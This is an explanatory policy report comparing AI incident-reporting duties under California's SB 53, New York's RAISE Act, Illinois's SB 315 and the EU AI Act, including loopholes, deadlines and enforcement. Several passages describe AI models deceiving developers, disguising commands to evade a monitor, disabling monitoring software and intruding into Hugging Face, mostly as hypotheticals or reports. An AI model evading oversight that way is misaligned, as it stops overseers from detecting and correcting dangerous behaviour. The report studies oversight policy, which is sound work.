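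Crash reports on self-driving cars are closer to the reports that new laws require from AI developers than earlier car or drug reports are. In both cases, the product is software that its maker can change at any time, and the maker holds most of the evidence of how it behaved. Police can see that a Tesla has hit a tree, but they usually need Tesla's data to confirm whether Autopilot was on. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that after a Model Y turning left killed a teacher in Batavia, Tesla's data showed that driver assistance had been engaged, and that the company also held the video.

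The public sees much less than NHTSA does. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims narrow. But *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its written accounts, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota have redacted almost none. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, so most of the public accounts are blank. Tesla's cars probably also drive the most miles with driver assistance on, so its large share of reports does not show that they are more dangerous.

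Even so, crashes leave evidence that the company does not control. Lambert's news site, Electrek, matches the redacted reports to local news stories by time, city, vehicle and outcome. NHTSA learned of the unreported crash that killed four people because a newspaper had covered it. In San Francisco, the agency knew to ask Cruise for the video because a woman had been injured. By contrast, an AI developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in an internal test may be the only one that knows about it, and a regulator cannot ask for the logs of a test it has never heard of.

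## California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report certain incidents to the state. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

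The incident-reporting duty is narrow. If someone stole a copy of a company's most capable model, the company would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text of the Act, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | Does someone have to die or suffer bodily injury? |
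|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or someone altering them or copying them out | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, property damage can be enough |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No |

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

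SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

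These conditions exclude some very costly events. If criminals directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that cost hospitals $2 billion, humans would have overseen the attack, so it would probably fall outside the definition. If a model stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies in unrelated thefts, those thefts might also fall outside it, because no single incident would reach $1 billion.

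Deception is the only category that can give the state a warning before any harm occurs. Suppose a developer's coding model learns that a monitoring program flags certain commands, and starts disguising them. The developer must report this only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer judges for itself. It also need not report deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, since researchers often run such tests and would otherwise have to report deception they had deliberately elicited. But it doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during an ordinary test of coding ability.

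### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

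The Act does not define "discovering". Suppose an automated monitor flags the coding model's disguised commands on 1 June, engineers confirm on 10 June that the model was evading the monitor, and a safety panel decides on 30 June that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The report could be due on 16 June, 25 June or 15 July, depending on which event counts as discovery.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53, leaves this question open. OpenAI investigates potential incidents and analyses whether each one meets the legal criteria for reporting. If one does, the company gathers information from the investigation and reports "within the required deadlines". A developer that starts counting only after this analysis could delay its report by delaying the analysis, much as General Motors' recall committee could delay a defect notice by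 not voting. California could reply that the Act lets developers amend their reports, which suggests that lawmakers expected companies to file the first report before they had all the facts.

The deadline shortens to 24 hours if the developer learns that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be Cal OES. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, that such authorities could respond faster and that the developer would still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days.

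The staff explained the 24-hour rule with the example of a developer that detects that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and an unused weapon may not have caused any of the harm that the definition requires. Read literally, the Act might not require the developer to call the police in that case. Most companies would surely call anyway, but the gap matters for any that wouldn't.

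The rule on corrections is also weak. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, whereas medical device makers such as Olympus must send a follow-up. Under SB 53, a developer could report an incident on time, discover the cause a month later and withhold it without breaking the reporting rule.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use a model internally for some time before releasing it, for instance to write code or help with research. Large frontier developers therefore have to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives Cal OES in writing.

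AI developers must submit the summaries even if nothing has gone wrong, just as carmakers must submit early-warning reports. This partly addresses the problem that a regulator cannot ask about an internal test it does not know exists. But early-warning reports contain counts and documents that NHTSA can compare with a company's files, while an AI developer decides what to assess and how much of the assessment to include in the summary.

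A developer cannot easily avoid the duty by assessing nothing. Its published framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents and how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The state can penalise a large developer that does not follow its framework, so one that promises to monitor its models for deception has to do so. SB 53 therefore deals with deliberate ignorance better than the TREAD Act does, although how much a company has to look for depends on what it promised.

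### Who can see the reports

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. The legislature said that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security.

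Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may struggle to describe a distinctive incident without revealing whose model was involved. If it publishes only totals, outsiders will learn little about what went wrong.

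They will also be unable to check whether companies report on time, a check that Everhart and colleagues made for medical devices. Cal OES could publish the number of days between discovery and report without naming anyone, but the Act doesn't require this, nor does it require the report form to ask for the date of discovery. Before the Act took effect, CalMatters (2025) noted that the law's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility.

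Employees can also provide information, as they did in the Ancure case. The Act forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation. It also protects these staff if they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

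### False statements and missing records

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview because, unlike the federal false-statements law that prosecutors used against General Motors, it is not limited to dealings with the government.

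A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law. Because this rule applies only to statements, the main protection against silence is the separate duty to report, which covers a narrow list of incidents.

SB 53's record-retention rule covers only the information a developer redacts from its published framework or transparency report (the document that must accompany a new model). The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

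The Act does not require developers to keep records of incidents. The five-year rule does not cover incident reports, because developers send them to Cal OES and do not publish them. A company could report that a model had briefly evaded its monitoring and then delete the logs in the normal course of business. It could also decide that an incident did not have to be reported and keep no record of why. A medical device maker, by contrast, has to document that decision and let FDA staff inspect the file.

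The Act also gives Cal OES no power of its own to inspect a developer's records. The Attorney General could demand documents in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and by then the company might have lawfully deleted them. The lack of a retention rule is probably the easiest gap in the Act to close, because keeping logs costs little compared with training a model, and developers would not have to disclose anything more.

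### Penalties, and developers that face none

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, breaks the ban on false statements, or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act has no criminal penalties.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money but had little revenue would have the same 15 days as OpenAI to report an incident, but the Act would not penalize it for staying silent. The state might still be able to sue under existing law, which the Act leaves intact, but that is a much weaker threat.

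Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter large developers, and reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. Unlike NHTSA's order on self-driving car crashes, the Act does not treat each day of delay as a separate violation, so a report that arrives a year late might count as one violation.

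Unlike NHTSA's penalties, SB 53's have no total cap, so fines could add up for a company that broke many rules. A lawsuit would also bring publicity and expose internal documents, which might worry a developer more than the fine. But SB 53 gives a company that wants to hide a single embarrassing incident little financial reason to report it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or of facts that gave them a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Theft of model weights would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred.

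SB 1047 also went far beyond reporting. It would have created a state board to oversee frontier models, required outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so that objection still largely applies. However, starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

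Wiener's new bill kept incident reporting but gave companies 15 days. (New York chose a stricter deadline.) In July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined an early version, the list of reportable incidents was still broad:

| Provision | Bill in early July 2025 | Act as signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or altering or copying them | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
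| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties needed for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Recipient of the 15-day report | Attorney General | Cal OES |
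| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Sent confidentially to Cal OES in summary |

The lower casualty threshold made the bill broader, but most of the other changes made it weaker. According to the committee's September analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Outside experts a developer hires to test its models therefore lack those protections, even though they may be among the few who know about a dangerous result.

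The committee's staff explained that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

There was a reasonable case for narrowing the list somewhat. Under the July wording, an employee who opened a file of model weights without permission might have created a critical safety incident. Bommasani and colleagues had also advised the state to start with a tightly defined set of harms. But so few companies train frontier models that Cal OES was never likely to receive nearly as many reports as the FDA, which gets thousands of reports about medical devices each day. SB 1047's test was whether a theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that test, companies would not have had to report trivial cases, and the state would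 still have learned about a stolen model before anyone used it to hurt people.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. They said the 15-day reporting deadline was too inflexible because a company might not yet know all the facts. This objection is weak, since the first report is short and the developer can amend it. The groups also called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, but that is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

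The same groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. That might be fair for a missing line in a transparency report, but it would defeat the purpose of the deadline for reporting incidents, because a developer could say nothing, wait to see whether the state found out, and then file its report without penalty.

Their best argument against a revenue threshold was that a small company can build a dangerous model, as they thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. The final Act only partly addresses their objection. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but face no penalty under the Act for failing to do so, and companies below the computing threshold have no duty to report.

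Anthropic supported the bill, in part because it relied on disclosure instead of the detailed technical requirements in SB 1047. The company argued that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also said that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed most of the practices in the bill. Anthropic would therefore have to change little to comply, while less careful competitors would have to do more.

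Because of the amendments, SB 53 did not cover the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's models. Wiener called this gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the Act into practice, Ziosi (2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

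### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, has published two analyses accusing OpenAI of breaking the Act. The accusations concern the duty to follow one's own framework and the ban on misleading statements, rather than a failure to report an incident. Outsiders can check compliance with these two provisions more easily than with incident reporting because the relevant documents are public.

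The first accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

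OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

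The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report describes the "High" rating as "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably think OpenAI had applied every safeguard the rating required. But OpenAI explained its narrower interpretation later in the report, which would help it argue it had acted in good faith.

The Act allows a good-faith defence to the charge of making a misleading statement, but not to the charge that a large developer failed to follow its framework. On the second charge, OpenAI would have to show that its reading of the framework was correct, and a court would have to interpret an unclear promise that the company wrote itself. If the court resolved the ambiguity in OpenAI's favour, developers would have a good reason to write vague frameworks.

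In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements such as SB 53's. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. That September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each kind of risk, but had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

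OpenAI had instead published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. The company again said it was confident it was complying. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

This accusation looks stronger than the one in February because it depends less on how a single phrase is read. The Act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, along with their results. If OpenAI assessed the three models for loss of control under the new framework, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess them, it may have failed to follow the framework.

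OpenAI has some possible defenses. In its framework, it promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It could also argue that its published evaluations covered the same dangers under other names, though that would be harder to defend for loss of control. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

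Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says Anthropic also wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53. She describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary safety policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. This is predictable when companies must follow rules they write themselves, since a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that this flexibility may be a strength, because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best safety standards. Ball's argument applies better to technical safeguards than to the reporting duty, because lawmakers can require a company to report a stolen model or keep its logs without knowing how best to make a model safe.

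In February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have sued OpenAI over either set of allegations.

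## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

In June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a much stricter bill on frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 closely follows California's law. It differs mainly in giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and in creating a state office to oversee them. Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026, which also sets a 72-hour deadline and adds yearly outside audits.

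### Who must report in New York

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same companies as SB 53 and, like that law, places extra duties on large frontier developers. It applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so a company in San Francisco can avoid it only by giving up New York customers. The Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges.

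New York also adopted California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word so, as in California, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

### When the 72 hours begin

The deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. It can therefore start before the developer has confirmed the incident. The reasonable-belief test depends on the facts rather than on what anyone concluded from them, so a safety team cannot put off the deadline by declining to form a view. But the Act counts only facts the developer actually learned, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission also counts what a more careful company would have found.

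Because the Act joins the two starting points with "or" and does not add "whichever comes first", a developer might argue that it can wait for its own determination. That argument is weak because it would make the words about reasonable belief pointless. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also says that developers must report any time they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

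Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), engineers find signs in the logs that a model has been disabling its monitoring software during ordinary work, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. They confirm it on 11 March (day 10).

| State | Report due if the count starts on day 0 | Report due if it starts on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 March | 14 March |
| California | 16 March | 26 March |

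In New York, the deadline depends on what the first logs showed. If they supported a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, the report is due on 4 March, a week before the engineers confirm anything. If they showed only an unexplained gap in the monitoring data, the reporting period starts only when the engineers learn enough to support that belief, and the report is due by 14 March at the latest. In California, the deadline depends on which day counts as discovery.

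A report due within three days will sometimes contain errors. New York lets the developer amend it but, like California, does not require the developer to do so. New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for incidents that put people in imminent danger. A developer that alerts the police under that rule must still file the ordinary report with the state, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

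### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The new office is part of the department that regulates New York's banks and insurers. It will receive and review incident reports and large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule for the summaries needs the office's agreement, unlike in California.

Large developers pay the office's costs. They must also file a statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact, and renew it every two years. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file this statement or to correct false information in it. This is the Act's only daily penalty, although a daily penalty for late incident reports would be more useful.

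The office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. It could therefore require follow-up reports, which would fix the weak rule on amendments. It could also require reports to give the date of discovery, so that it can tell how late they are. A rule requiring developers to keep their logs would be easier to challenge, because the Act mentions extra reporting and publication but not extra record-keeping. The Act also does not expressly let the office inspect a developer's files.

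As in California, the public will learn little directly from incident reports. They are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and the office's annual reports, starting in 2028, will describe incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form.

### What the June 2025 bill would have required

The bill that the legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter on nearly every point except the number of casualties that counted as a catastrophe:

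| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that face penalties for not reporting | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
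| Casualties in the definition of the gravest harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Records of safety tests | Kept while the model is deployed, plus five years | No duty |
| Unredacted safety plan | Kept while the model is deployed, plus five years | Redacted passages kept for five years |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

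Of the provisions dropped from the June bill, the requirement to keep test records would probably have been the most useful for detecting concealment. Developers would have had to record the specific tests they used to assess a model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records until five years after withdrawing the model. An investigator who suspected that a company had hidden a dangerous result could have compared its claims with the records or had someone rerun the tests. The final Act lets developers delete test results at any time, unless they redacted those results from a published document. Even the June bill did not require developers to keep logs of incidents that happened outside a test.

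The original list of incidents would have given the state earlier warning, because it included events that did not have to injure anyone to be reportable. These were the escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model, and the critical failure of a technical control, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

New York also created the same gap for start-ups as California when it changed the definition of a large developer to depend on revenue instead of spending. Under the final Act, a start-up that has spent $200 million on training but sold almost nothing risks no fine for hiding an incident, whereas it would have risked a $10 million fine under the June bill.

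The final Act's ban on false statements is broader than the June bill's in some ways and narrower in others. The June bill banned only knowing falsehoods in or about the documents it required, but it expressly covered omissions. The final Act adopts California's ban, which also covers careless falsehoods and statements made elsewhere, but has a good-faith exception. The Act no longer mentions omissions. If a developer misled people by leaving something out, as Cruise did in its crash reports, prosecutors would have to argue that what remained was misleading.

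Hochul had a strong bargaining position. In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for legislators' promise to pass agreed changes afterwards, called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then reached a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026.

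Bores kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. The compromise also added the office and the summaries of internal risk to the June bill. Developers must describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle risks. That wording could help the state in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's ambiguous safeguards. Neither version gave employees specific protection for reporting violations, which is notable because an anonymous letter from staff exposed the Ancure scheme.

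### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. It uses the same definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident as the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027, although the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

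In Illinois, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. New York's alternative, which starts the clock when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred, is not in the Illinois law, so developers there cannot argue for waiting until they have made that determination. Reports go to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. In the earlier example, the Illinois report would be due on 4 March if the first logs supported a reasonable belief.

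Illinois was the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note for the law firm Skadden). Every year, a large developer must give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

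The law does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and false statements, and the duty to report incidents is in a different part. An auditor may still find an unreported incident, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and checking that the developer follows it should involve looking at some real cases.

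The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents, so the evidence may remain only in the company's files. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But Illinois, like New York and California, does not require it to keep the logs of an incident, so it may already have deleted them when an auditor arrives ten months later.

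Illinois does more than New York to help employees speak up. It gives safety staff much the same protections as SB 53 does, including an anonymous internal reporting channel at large developers. The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee, not just safety staff, who reports a violation in good faith.

Illinois sets the same penalties as New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and also applies them only to large developers. A developer that skips its audit risks them too.

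### When a federal report can replace a state one

New York and Illinois both planned for a possible federal reporting duty. In New York, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. It must send New York a copy of each federal report when it files the report, and breaking the federal standard counts as breaking the RAISE Act. SB 53 contains a similar clause.

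The Illinois clause is broader because a developer that follows a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole Act, not just the duty to report incidents. But it is harder to satisfy because the standard must also require independent audits, including audits of incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit clause does not expressly cover. Illinois does not require developers to send it copies of their federal reports, so the state might never learn of an incident unless a federal agency shared the information.

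Because guidance documents can qualify, these clauses could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable. If a developer chose to follow federal guidance instead of New York's reporting rule and then ignored the guidance, New York could seek a penalty even though the federal government could not. This would work only if the guidance covered incident reporting and state officials could read it.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models has so far not met the second condition. An order from President Trump asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It still had not published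 the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it centres on independent audits and internal controls. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary. A company that breaks them by hiding an incident may be embarrassed, but the commitment itself does not allow the government to fine the company.

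### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has also tried to remove state AI laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes a year of these attempts, none of which was a statute. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act.

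The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. No court has settled the question. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court ruled. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore have some effect even if its legal theory is wrong. The threat did not stop Illinois. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI rules despite Trump's warning.

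Congress could override the state laws much more securely. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

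On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach called floor preemption, in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The bill was still being rewritten at the end of November. Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

Floor preemption is difficult to apply when a state's reporting duties are stricter than federal ones in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose Congress required developers to report every theft of model weights within five days, whether or not it caused injury. New York's 72-hour deadline would be shorter, but its law would cover a narrower set of incidents. The state could keep its deadline for those incidents if courts compared the laws one provision at a time, but might lose it if they compared the laws as a whole.

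### One national rule or several state rules

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer argued that a patchwork of confusing, costly state policies would hold the United States back in its competition with China. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending nationwide and objected to California and New York dictating policy for everyone. Levi and colleagues also warn of an emerging patchwork.

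The extra burden of incident reporting looks small. After one incident, a developer would have to notify Cal OES, New York's office and two authorities in Illinois. But all three states require much the same short description and define the incidents in nearly identical words, so a developer could send one report to all of them within 72 hours. Illinois's audit will cost more, though no other state has yet imposed a conflicting one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all the state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

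A better argument for a national rule is that a federal agency could do more with the reports. It could combine them with classified intelligence, and it would see incidents from every developer in one place. State offices may struggle to hire people who can judge whether a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports achieve little without that kind of expertise, as happened when NHTSA staff misunderstood the technology in the Cobalt.

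Supporters of state rules can answer that no federal reporting duty exists to replace them. The three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market by lawmakers' estimate, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois, and few developers would withdraw from all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have effectively created a national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes signs of a wider consensus and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States can improve on each other's work, as Illinois did when it simplified New York's deadline and added an auditor.

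These laws also repeat each other's mistakes. All three states adopted the narrow definition of an incident that left the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion outside SB 53, so a company could comply with all three laws and still keep a similar event secret. A federal law with a broader definition would fix this in every state. If it set a minimum standard that states could exceed, they could keep stricter deadlines and require developers to retain logs, but developers would not get the single rulebook that is their main reason for wanting a national law.

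## The EU AI Act's serious-incident duty for the most capable models

The European Union adopted its reporting duty for AI developers in 2024, before any of the three US states did. Its AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the state laws, allows much larger fines and lets the regulator demand a company's documents. But the duty applies only after harm has occurred, so a developer may not have to report a model that has begun to behave dangerously but hasn't hurt anyone.

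Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, no required contents for reports and no period for keeping records. For those details, most developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

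### Which developers must report

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, has systemic risk. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

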